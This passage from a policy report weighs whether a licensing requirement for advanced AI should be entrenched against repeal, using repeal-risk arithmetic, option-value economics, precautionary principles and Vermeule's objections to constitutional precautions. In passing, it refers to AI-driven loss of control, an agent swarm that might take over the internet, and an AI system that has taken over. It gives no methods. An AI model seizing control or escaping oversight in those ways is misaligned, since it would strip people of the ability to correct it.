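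These shifts are evidence of volatility, but like the revocation of Biden's order, they can't show which position was right. They also came from one president, not a legislative majority, and the rhetoric changed faster than the law. IANS noted that the excerpts from the Shenzhen speech identified no new executive action, bill or rule to be withdrawn.

Volatility isn't clearly a reason for entrenchment, either. A government that changes its mind within weeks is more likely to repeal a safeguard the country needs, but it may also restore it sooner.

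### The speed of harm and the speed of law

Premise 4 is needed because a legislature can reverse a wrongful repeal just as it can reverse any other law. The danger is that the repeal could lead to extinction before the legislature corrects it. The premise is easy to skip because the claim that a wrongful repeal could lead to extinction seems sufficient without it.

Suppose that repealing the licence adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and that re-enacting it takes four years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 99 per cent, and the chance of getting through all four is 0.99^4, or about 96 per cent. The repeal has therefore added a risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, the chance of getting through four years is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, and the added risk is about 59 per cent. For a yearly chance p and a gap of T years, the formula is

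added risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Added chance per year | Licence restored after 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 89% |

Four years is an invented figure, but a country could plausibly take that long to correct its mistake. It might take a year for evidence of the mistake to build up, two more years to reach the next election, six months to pass a bill and six months to rehire the testers. The real gap between the end of Biden's order and Trump's fuller one was a little over sixteen months. Over that period, the added risk would be about 1.3 per cent at the lower yearly rate and 26 per cent at the higher one. Restoring a repealed statute would probably take longer, because Congress would have to pass it again.

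Governments can act quickly after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, which began two months after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Financial reform was slower, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act about a year after unemployment peaked at 10 per cent. But both disasters left the government able to respond. Mark and Scher argue that with AI more capable than humans, responding after a disaster may be too late.

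Much therefore depends on whether smaller disasters come first. Forecasting Research's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some panel members expected such warnings to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. But optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

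Some people expect the harm to come quickly. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. He was describing damage of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which is far less than extinction. But if that timescale is right, the danger could arrive before the next election.

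The panel's median forecasts imply much lower yearly risks. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 1 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. That is roughly 0.2 per cent a year, or a little under 1 per cent over a four-year gap, and a repeal would add only part of this total risk. The 59 per cent in the example therefore requires a yearly risk about a hundred times greater than the median expert expects, though Yampolskiy would presumably find it plausible. The 1 per cent rate is less extreme than it looks, because the danger may be concentrated in a short period. If a total risk of 5 per cent falls entirely within five years, the rate in those years is about 1 per cent a year.

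The formula also assumes that the danger begins on the day of the repeal and ends on the day of re-enactment, but neither is certain. If no company will have a dangerous model for another three years, a four-year gap exposes the country for only one year, and at the 20 per cent rate the added risk is 20 per cent instead of 59. But if model weights published during the gap keep adding 1 per cent a year for ten years after the licence is restored, the total added risk rises from 4 per cent to 13.

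Repeals can also recur. Five four-year gaps spread over forty years would add about 18 per cent at the 1 per cent rate.

Gradual loss of control may leave legislators decades to change course, which ought to favour an ordinary statute. But growing dependence on AI also slows correction. Premise 4 therefore depends on how fast the harm comes compared with how fast people can still correct it.

Suppose entrenchment lowers the chance of a wrongful repeal from 30 to 10 per cent but raises the chance of wrongful retention by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that extinction would kill eight billion people, and that wrongly retaining a licence would hold back medicines that could have saved 10 million. On the expected-value version of the argument, entrenchment is then worthwhile if h, the chance that a wrongful repeal ends in catastrophe before anyone corrects it, is above about 0.19 per cent.

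If the repeal adds 20 per cent a year, the country reaches that level in about three days. At 1 per cent a year it takes about ten weeks, still less time than most legislatures would need to find their mistake and pass the law again. At 0.1 per cent a year they would have nearly two years, and at 0.01 per cent nearly nineteen, enough for several elections. If a wrongly retained licence could itself lead to extinction, C would be much larger and the legislature would have longer in every case.

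## Option value when both the harm and the rule are hard to undo

A legislature could wait ten years and decide on the licence with better evidence, or pass it now and leave its successors a way to repeal it. Comparing wrongful repeal with wrongful retention omits these options because it treats the licence as a one-time decision. Economists analyse such choices using option value, a concept they developed for forests and pollution long before anyone applied it to AI.

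### The redwood forest

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their example, which Sunstein retells, the authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. Once logged, the forest can't be brought back. The authorities don't yet know how much people will value the forest in future, but they expect to find out.

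Here is the argument with invented numbers and no discounting. Logging now earns $15 million in the first decade and leaves land worth $50 million in the second. Preserving the forest earns nothing in the first decade. In the second, the forest will be worth $90 million if people turn out to want wilderness and $10 million if they don't, with even odds. The average is $50 million, so an analyst who uses only the average will recommend logging, which yields a total of $65 million, compared with $50 million for preservation.

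The analyst has forgotten that the authorities can decide again. If they preserve the forest and it turns out to be worth $90 million, they keep it. If it turns out to be worth only $10 million, they log it then and have land worth $50 million. The average of $90 million and $50 million is $70 million, so preserving the forest is better by $5 million.

The option value is $20 million, the difference between the $70 million and the analyst's $50 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which in simpler notation is

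option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D is the later value of the developed land, P is the later value of the preserved land, and E means the average over everything the authorities might learn. The first term is what they get on average if they choose after learning, and the second is what they get on average if they have to choose before. The difference can't be negative, because people who have learned something can always make the choice they would have made anyway. The difference also doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. Fisher describes it as the value of information to someone who can still choose, since authorities who have already cut down the forest can't act on what they learn about it.

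Fisher later set out three conditions for option value, which Sunstein quotes: people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, they can expect to become less uncertain with time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. All three are necessary. If redwoods grew back overnight, the authorities could log now and change their minds later. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay gains nothing if people can never resolve their uncertainty.

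Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a lot like cutting down the forest in Arrow and Fisher's example, and to that extent their result supports a licence that prevents it. But only one choice in their example is irreversible, and a licence that no later majority can repeal is also hard to undo.

### A model with two kinds of irreversibility

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility in one model. The sunk costs of an environmental policy are a reason to wait for better information before adopting it. Lingering pollution is a reason to act sooner, because each year of delay does damage that no later policy can remove. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses both effects because it is used to decide whether to adopt a policy, not when.

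In Pindyck's main example, a country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage a year while it remains in the environment, and 2 per cent of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. After ten years the country will learn whether the annual damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. A policy that ends all emissions costs $2 billion, which cannot be recovered. The discount rate is 4 per cent, so a dollar ten years from now is worth about 67 cents today.

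A ton emitted today does damage at a rate of $20 a year, and the present value of that damage shrinks by about 6 per cent a year, 2 per cent from decay and 4 per cent from discounting. The total present value is $20 divided by 0.06, or about $333 per ton. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and the present value of the damage from emissions that continue forever is $100 million divided by 0.04, or $2.5 billion. Since the policy costs $2 billion, adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a net gain of $0.5 billion.

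At $10 a ton, however, the policy would prevent only $1.25 billion of damage and wouldn't be worth its cost. At $30 a ton it would prevent $3.75 billion. The policy breaks even at $16 a ton, so a country that waits will adopt it only if the damage turns out to be high.

Waiting saves the country $2 billion today, but there is an even chance that it will spend the same amount in ten years. That expected later cost is worth $0.67 billion today, so waiting saves a net $1.33 billion.

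But waiting allows ten more years of emissions, which do $0.824 billion of damage. There is also an even chance that the damage turns out to be low and the country never adopts the policy, and the emissions that would then continue add an expected $0.419 billion. Waiting therefore costs $1.243 billion and saves $1.330 billion, for a net gain of $0.087 billion, even though the policy passes the ordinary test.

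The result is close, and Pindyck shows how easily it changes:

| Version of the example | Waiting saves ($bn) | Waiting costs ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year instead of 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Country can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, by 0.098 |
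| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |

Halving the decay rate makes the damage last longer, which strengthens the case for acting now. Supporters of AI safeguards have this effect in mind.

### A rule that can be undone is worth adopting earlier

In the third version, the decay rate is again 2 per cent, but a country that has adopted the policy can reverse it after ten years and recover 90 per cent of the cost, or $1.8 billion. If the damage turns out to be low, the country reverses the policy and accepts $1.25 billion of damage from further pollution. Acting now is better than waiting in this version because a mistaken policy costs much less, even though the pollution is no worse than before.

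The right to reverse is useless if the country can recover less than 62.5 per cent of the cost, because the money recovered wouldn't cover the $1.25 billion of renewed damage. By Pindyck's formula, acting now is better than waiting only if the country can recover at least about 75 per cent.

This is a problem for supporters of entrenchment. A legislature that isn't sure a licensing requirement is necessary has a better case for passing one now if its successors can repeal it. If it insists on making the requirement permanent, it needs stronger evidence before passing anything, and if waiting for that evidence takes ten years, the requirement protects nobody during that time.

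Whether a rule's costs can be recovered is a separate question from how easily the rule can be repealed. Suppose a law makes AI companies spend billions on testing centres that nobody else wants. A legislature might be able to repeal it by a simple majority, but almost none of the money would be recovered. If a licensing requirement's only costs are inspectors' salaries and delays, those costs stop when the requirement ends, but a blocking minority may be able to keep it in force for decades.

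Running costs are highly recoverable in Pindyck's sense. If the $2 billion were the present value of spending $80 million a year forever, ending the policy in year ten would save $2 billion in year-ten money, a 100 per cent recovery. Much of the cost of an AI licence is probably a running cost. Equipment costs are less recoverable. The laboratory that cost $20 million and could be resold for $12 million has a recoverable share of 60 per cent, slightly below the level at which reversal is worthwhile in Pindyck's example.

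Formal entrenchment makes it less likely that a later majority can reverse a rule at all. Practical entrenchment often reduces what the country recovers if a majority does reverse it, for instance through long contracts or an industry that depends on the rule. Pindyck thinks political sunk costs are large in any case, because governments find it hard to adopt new policies and to change existing ones.

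Pindyck also expects companies to delay some of their investments if they think the government may reverse the policy. Because they have spent less by then, a larger share of the policy's cost is recoverable. Under an AI safeguard, a developer that waits until after the next election to build a test laboratory saves money if the licence requirement is repealed, but its models get worse tests until then.

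### If later majorities reverse the wrong rules

In Pindyck's model, the country reverses the policy only when reversal is right. Supporters of entrenchment don't expect later majorities to be that reliable. The extension below, which is original to this report, allows the later majority to make mistakes.

Suppose the country has adopted the policy and can recover $1.8 billion by reversing it in year ten. If the damage is low, reversal costs $1.25 billion in renewed pollution, for a net gain of $0.55 billion. If the damage is high, reversal costs $3.75 billion, for a net loss of $1.95 billion. The later majority always reverses the policy when the damage is low, and wrongly reverses it with probability w when the damage is high. With even odds of high and low damage, the right to reverse is worth keeping if

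0.5 × 0.55 > 0.5 × w × 1.95

The country should keep the right if w, the chance that the majority gets the high-damage case wrong, is below about 28 per cent, even though a wrongful reversal does three and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. The limit falls to 14 per cent if the majority also misses half of the correct reversals. If instead low damage is three times as likely as high damage, the limit rises to 85 per cent.

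Waiting doesn't avoid the problem of a bad later majority, because a majority that would wrongly reverse an existing policy might well refuse to adopt it if its predecessors had waited. If the chance of error is the same in both cases, the expected gains over never adopting the policy, in billions of today's dollars, are as follows.

| Chance that the later majority gets the high-damage case wrong | Wait ten years | Adopt now, reversible | Adopt now, permanent |
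|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.684 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.619 | 0.500 |
| 28% | 0.422 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.293 | 0.358 | 0.500 |

Waiting never comes first. A fairly reliable later majority makes the reversible policy best, and an unreliable one makes the permanent policy best.

The value of keeping the right to reverse also depends on how bad the high-damage case is. If the damage is $300 a ton instead of $30, the policy prevents $37.5 billion of damage and a wrongful reversal loses $35.7 billion. The right to reverse is then worth keeping only if w is below about 1.5 per cent. Few people would trust any legislature to be that reliable, so the case for entrenchment is strong at this level of damage.

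But the example so far assumes that keeping the policy costs nothing beyond the original $2 billion. The rule might also hold back useful products for as long as it lasts, whether the damage is high or low. If that costs $100 million a year, the present value in year ten is $2.5 billion. A correct reversal then gains $3.05 billion and a wrongful one loses $33.2 billion, so the limit rises from 1.5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

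| Lasting cost of keeping the rule | Limit on w if high damage is $30 a ton | Limit on w if high damage is $300 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1.5% |
| $20 million a year | 72% | 3% |
| $100 million a year | None, since reversal always pays | 9% |
| $400 million a year | None, since reversal always pays | 41% |

These dollar figures have nothing to do with AI, and 9 per cent is not an estimate for a real licence. But they show that both sides have to estimate the lasting losses from the rule and the later majority's error rate, as well as the harm from a wrongful repeal.

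### What happened when economists calibrated both effects

Pindyck chose figures mainly to show how the model works. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) used climate data to find out which irreversibility matters more. In its model, a country can stop emitting but can't use negative emissions to undo past pollution. It can also pay once for a policy that cuts accumulated pollution to the desired level, at a sunk cost per ton.

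The policy cost of $27.28 a ton comes from the economist William Nordhaus's climate model. At that cost, the country should allow less pollution than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities. The effects of the two irreversibilities cancel at about $10 a ton. Below that, the country should allow more pollution, because it can clean up cheaply later. Earlier studies by Charles Kolstad, and by Fisher and Urvashi Narain, had found that the two irreversibilities together favour weaker emissions controls.

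For AI, the equivalent of clean-up cost is the cost of regaining control after a mistake. A government can take more risk now if it could later restore a repealed licensing requirement and fix the damage cheaply. It should be more careful beforehand if recovery may be extremely expensive, as it may be once the weights of a dangerous model have spread or officials can no longer run the power grid without AI.

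Other climate papers describe the same trade-off without resolving it. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighs the risk of having to speed up climate policy in the worst case against the risk of having been too cautious. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) gives a condition for acting early. The option value of avoiding climate damage, plus the cost of adjusting after doing too little, must exceed the option value of avoiding sunk investments, plus the cost of adjusting after doing too much. No general theorem establishes which sum is larger, so anyone who cites "option value" for or against entrenching an AI rule still has to estimate both.

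### Why more uncertainty can favour waiting

In Pommeret and Prieur's model, greater uncertainty lowers the pollution that the country should allow, but it also makes the country wait longer before paying for the policy. The second effect may seem odd, because people often say that governments should act on AI now precisely because nobody knows how dangerous it is.

The last row of Pindyck's results shows why uncertainty alone doesn't justify that. If the later damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting grows from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. If the damage turns out to be high, the country has the policy from year ten onwards whether it waited or not. The two choices lead to different results if the damage turns out to be low, and spending $2 billion to prevent the pollution is a bigger mistake when the damage is $0 a ton than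 when it is $10. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the value of waiting depends on the chance of learning that the problem is small.

The effect can be large. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), models a country that can act at any time while the damage per ton changes randomly forever. In this model, uncertainty multiplies the break-even level of damage by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the damage becomes more volatile. With a 4 per cent discount rate, no upward trend and volatility of 20 per cent a year, γ is 2, so the country should wait until the policy's benefits are twice its costs. If volatility is 40 per cent, it should wait until the benefits are nearly four times the costs.

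But the average damage is fixed in these results. If the high figure rises from $30 to $300 and the low figure stays at $10, the average rises, and acting now comes out ahead by about $4 billion. So the popular argument works if people mean that AI might be far worse than they had assumed, with no offsetting chance that it is milder, but not if they only mean that the estimates are unreliable in both directions.

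Uncertainty also stops favouring delay if the country can undo the policy cheaply. With 90 per cent of the cost recoverable, acting now beats waiting by $0.098 billion when the later damage could be either $10 or $30, and by the same amount when the range widens to $0 or $40. Supporters of a safeguard who face doubts about the evidence can therefore strengthen their case by making it easier to reverse, as long as they trust later majorities enough.

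### Whether waiting teaches anyone about AI

In Pindyck's two-period model, the country learns the size of the damage in year ten, whatever it does. With AI, what people learn may depend on whether they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms show up only when people use AI in the real world, so people may learn very little about those harms by waiting.

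Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but causes damage of 3 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Someone who ignores learning should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 33 per cent. If society can reverse adoption after seeing the harm, full adoption is worthwhile when that chance is below about 49 per cent, because the first period works as a test. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worthwhile only when the chance is below about 21 per cent.

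Reversibility therefore favours both an early licence that the country can drop and an early release that the company can withdraw. It also suggests treating models on a company's own servers differently from published weights. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and learn from.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down, and it may care less about the harms than society does. The regulator's best worst-case policy is to cap how fast the company can scale up and adjust the cap as new information arrives. Scaling up slowly preserves the option of stopping if the news is bad.

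Under the model's assumptions, this cap is also the only policy of its kind that the regulator never has a reason to abandon, so nobody needs to bind future regulators to it. This result is a weaker argument against entrenchment than it seems, because the regulator's goals in the model never change, whereas supporters of entrenchment fear later majorities with different goals.

### Why extinction doesn't fit the models

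All of these models need a later period in which people use what they have learned. Nobody can learn from human extinction, so waiting has option value only if smaller failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, come first.

Adding a risk of extinction to Pindyck's example doesn't solve the problem by itself. Waiting with a perfectly reliable later majority is worth $0.587 billion. If waiting also carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and extinction counts only as losing the chance to make the year-ten decision, its value falls to $0.528 billion. That is still more than the $0.5 billion value of adopting a permanent policy now, but no sensible government would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction to gain $28 million.

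Pindyck describes a more careful model by Narain and Fisher, in which more pollution makes a catastrophe more likely and the catastrophe permanently reduces everyone's wellbeing to zero. Pindyck notes that this risk acts as a higher discount rate. For example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe would raise a 4 per cent rate to about 5 per cent. Later years count for less because people may not be there to enjoy them. Discounting this way is reasonable for someone deciding whether to build a factory, but it misses most of what Parfit thought was bad about the end of humanity.

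Using the model therefore requires putting a price on extinction, and people don't agree on one. Sunstein quotes sceptics who find it hard to imagine a price for any irreversible loss, and replies that people do put prices on the risk of such losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. The amount depends on the assumed utility function, the formula that converts consumption into wellbeing, but even the more conservative versions imply that society spends far too little on AI safety.

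In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a regulator that has to write the rules for an AI company before learning how productive safety research is. In a scenario that uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. If the company instead has to do safety research first and follow its original development path later, the risk falls to 8 per cent at the lowest research productivity the rule allows for, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the risk and the loss separately and doesn't put a price on the risk. Most people would presumably accept that trade, but without a price it would be much harder to judge a cut in risk from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent for the same loss.

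The dollar value assigned to extinction can outweigh every other term in the calculation. If waiting carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and each of eight billion lives is valued at an invented $1 million, the expected loss is $8 billion. That is about ninety times the $0.087 billion advantage of waiting in Pindyck's original example, so the decay rate and the recoverable share hardly affect the result. A permanent rule that added the same chance of extinction would add the same expected loss.

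## Precautionary principles applied to both sides

Legislators who can't agree on how bad extinction would be, or how likely it is, may want a decision rule that requires neither judgment. Precautionary principles, which call for protective action before anyone has proved a harm, especially a grave or irreversible one, seem to offer such a rule. Adrian Vermeule, who wrote *Legislative Entrenchment* with Posner, cites a count of nineteen versions of the principle in his chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, from *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). The few that matter here support very different amounts of caution.

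### From the Rio wording to maximin

*The Rio Declaration* (1992) contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. If the same rule applied to AI, legislators could not postpone the licence just because nobody has proved that AI can cause extinction. The licence would still have to be cost-effective, and the rule doesn't establish that it is.

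Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, contrasts this with strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the declaration issued by a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread. The Wingspread version covers threats of any size to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. An AI licence works similarly, since the company can't release a model that hasn't passed the tests.

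Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, defends two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Sunstein bases this on option value, as with the redwood forest. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case, and Sunstein gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty instead of risk.

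In this vocabulary, people face risk when they can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. Such uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is whether Norway will still be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could probably be persuaded to name a probability, but nobody should act on it.

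For such cases, some people recommend maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it for certain environmental decisions in a 2006 essay that Sunstein (2024) quotes at length in *We simply do not know*. In Gardiner's example, option A ends with either $100 or being shot, and option B with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B. Sunstein notes that A might be better if it had a 99.99999 per cent chance of paying the $100 and B had the same chance of ending in the slap.

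Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a requirement that the threat be realistic:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about the gains that caution gives up.
- The riskier options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
- The threat is credible, not just conceivable.

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops were both cases for maximin. Sunstein remarks that the crops, along with Elster's example of nuclear power, now look "badly out of date" as such cases, which should worry anyone who feels sure that AI is one.

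### Whether AI meets the conditions

People could hardly accept extinction or permanent disempowerment. The threat is probably also credible enough, given the median estimate of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey, though LeCun would presumably disagree.

It is unclear whether anyone has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within fifty years. Milton Friedman denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that inferring probabilities from choices doesn't show that the chooser knows the odds, since one could do the same with his two Labradors.

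But Sunstein also thinks that pure uncertainty is rare, and that officials can usually name a range and try break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even at the bottom of that range. This method is harder to apply to AI. In the earlier example, entrenchment was worthwhile if a wrongful repeal had more than about a 0.19 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If we know only that the chance is between 0.01 and 10 per cent, the break-even point falls inside the range, and the analysis can't show whether entrenchment is worthwhile.

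So AI may well meet this condition. But if supporters of entrenchment treat the survey's 5 per cent as a reliable estimate, they have a probability, and the argument for maximin no longer applies.

AI fits worst with the condition about gains. Eliminating its worst cases, Sunstein writes, would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". How much is lost depends on the safeguard. A ban on all advanced AI gives up a great deal, while a licence that delays each model by four months gives up fairly little, unless the delay is holding up a cure.

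Sunstein considers this condition too strict to be much use, because nobody needs a principle to recommend caution that costs almost nothing. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both roughly without knowing any probabilities. A society that ignored the cost could spend everything it had on one hazard of unknown probability and have nothing left for another with a 90 per cent chance of causing extremely serious damage.

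*There is no core to precaution* (2009) is more sceptical. It disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and argues that a few practices from navigation match them better.

### Adopting a safeguard and entrenching it

If AI meets every condition, maximin supports passing the licence when the worst case without it is worse than the worst case with it. That doesn't show that repeal should take 67 votes. The Rio wording doesn't show this either, because it concerns reasons for postponing a measure and doesn't address how a later government may end one.

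Later majorities can apply precautionary principles too, so a precautionary argument for regulating AI doesn't by itself justify binding them. If a legislature ten years from now still doesn't know whether AI could cause extinction, it will have the same reason to keep a licensing requirement for AI as its predecessor had to pass it. Entrenchment adds protection only if the later legislature is likely to ignore that reason. That is a claim about how future politicians will behave, which evidence that AI is dangerous can't establish.

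Sunstein's point about political delay comes closest to justifying limits on future majorities, because politicians focused on the next election are tempted to repeal precautions as well as delay them. But the present majority can be short-sighted too. It gets credit now for passing a tough, permanent law, while many of the people who would have to live with a bad one are too young to vote.

The Irreversible Harm principle helps supporters of entrenchment even less. A licence keeps open the option of stopping a dangerous model, but entrenching it closes off the option of dropping the licence.

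### Why the principle can forbid both courses

Precautionary principles also apply to entrenching an AI licence, because doing so would be new, uncertain in its effects and hard to reverse. None of the three states with frontier AI laws has done it.

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, supporters of entrenchment would have to prove that it was safe, for instance that the rule won't block a better safeguard invented in 2040. They can't, so the principle forbids entrenchment. But opponents want 51 votes to be enough to remove the licence, and they can't prove that this is safe either. The principle therefore also forbids their option, along with every threshold in between.

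Sunstein's 2002 article "The Paralyzing Principle" argues that a precautionary principle can rule out every option. It gives the example of a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water. At worst, the existing limit might have caused over 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have prevented as few as six deaths. The expense could also have caused deaths, because regulatory costs can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On a disputed low-end estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the stricter limit could itself have caused nearly 30 deaths a year. A principle against taking any such chance would rule out both limits.

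Confining the principle to irreversible or catastrophic harms doesn't solve the problem. Sunstein warns that irreversible harms are sometimes "on all sides" and that regulation itself may cause them. He also accepts that eliminating a worst case sometimes creates far more serious problems than it solves. Maximin doesn't solve the problem either. If wrongful repeal of an ordinary licence could lead to extinction, and an entrenched licence could lead to extinction by blocking a better rule, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

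Sunstein suggests that people overlook this because they notice only some of the effects. A legislature that votes just after something like the July break-in will see the danger of wrongful repeal, while one that votes just after a licence has held up a cancer drug will see the danger of wrongful retention. In either case, its members will believe they are being careful.

The Rio wording avoids paralysis because it only stops people from dismissing a danger as unproven. It stops opponents of binding future majorities from dismissing the danger from AI this way, but it also stops supporters from dismissing the danger of a locked-in mistake.

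### Entrenchment as a precaution against political risk

Constitutional lawyers were arguing about precaution long before environmental regulators were. Vermeule treats constitutional rules as ways of managing political risks, which arise from how a system distributes power and include dictatorship, corruption and the oppression of minorities. The wrongful repeal of an AI licence would be another such risk, and entrenchment is a precaution against it.

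Vermeule sets out the best case for such precautions before criticising them. One argument is that once a political risk has materialised, people may be unable to do anything about it. His example, from Plutarch, is a law of the Roman consul Publicola that let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could later prove the victim's guilt. A tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to put on trial, and the same goes for an AI system that had taken over.

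*Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the book's next chapter, sets out four objections to precautions of this kind: futility, jeopardy, perversity and the availability of remedies after the event. Vermeule adapts the first three from the economist Albert Hirschman.

A precaution is futile if the people it is meant to restrain can evade it. Alexander Hamilton raised this objection to a proposed ban on peacetime armies. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had needed troops to deal with uprisings, and Hamilton expected a national government in the same position to stretch the exception for emergencies or break the rule. A government that thinks it is losing an AI race would have similar motives. It could declare an emergency, or keep the licence in name only. Judges might not stop it, since in a crisis they too worry about what will happen if they rule against the government.

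Entrenchment that always failed would do little good but also little harm, because it couldn't lock in a bad rule. A worse possibility is that it fails during an AI race, when the country most needs safety tests, but holds in quiet years, when a useless licensing rule affects too few people for anyone to try to evade it.

Jeopardy means that a precaution raises other risks. An entrenched licence may delay medicines, and it also gives power to a minority. If the two-thirds rule covers amendments as well as repeal, 34 members could demand favours before allowing a routine update. Vermeule makes a similar complaint about the Senate filibuster, arguing that a faction can oppress people by stopping the government from working as well as by taking it over. Supporters of entrenchment can accept this objection more easily than the others, because they can tolerate delayed medicines and some ugly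 bargaining in exchange for a lower chance of extinction.

They can't answer the charge of perversity that way, because a perverse precaution raises the risk it is meant to lower. Hamilton warned that if Americans rejected the Constitution for fear of a national army, they would end up with rival states, each with its own army. Vermeule's main modern example is the separation of powers, which guards against dictatorship but may cause so much gridlock that a frustrated public welcomes a dictator. An entrenched AI licence could fail in a similar way if voters grew so angry at a rule nobody could change that they backed a party that scrapped every AI safeguard at once.

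The evidence that gridlock leads to dictatorship comes mostly from Latin America, and Vermeule concedes that it is contested. But if such effects are possible at all, entrenchment isn't automatically the safe choice. Vermeule wants lawmakers to compare how far a precaution lowers its target risk with how far it raises others. Suppose entrenchment cuts the chance of a catastrophe through wrongful repeal from 1 to 0.4 per cent, and raises the chance of one through backlash or an outdated rule from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The total risk falls from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent. If the second risk rises to 0.8 per cent instead, entrenchment increases the total to 1.2 per cent.

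Vermeule's remaining objection is that remedies after the event can make precautions unnecessary. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Mississippi tax on oil sold to the Coast Guard, relying on an old doctrine that a state's power to tax the federal government was a power to destroy it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that the power to tax was not the power to destroy "while this Court sits", because judges could deal with a destructive tax when one arose.

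That reasoning works reasonably well for the hospital with the faulty diagnostic model, but there would be no courts after extinction. The objection therefore fails where a loss is both irreversible and large enough to end our ability to correct errors.

The failure of remedies after the event shows only that somebody has to act before the catastrophe, which an ordinary licence already requires companies to do. To justify entrenchment, supporters still need premise 4, that a wrongful repeal could lead to catastrophe before a later majority restored the licence. And if an entrenched rule did permanent harm, a remedy after the event would also come too late.

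### Bias on both sides

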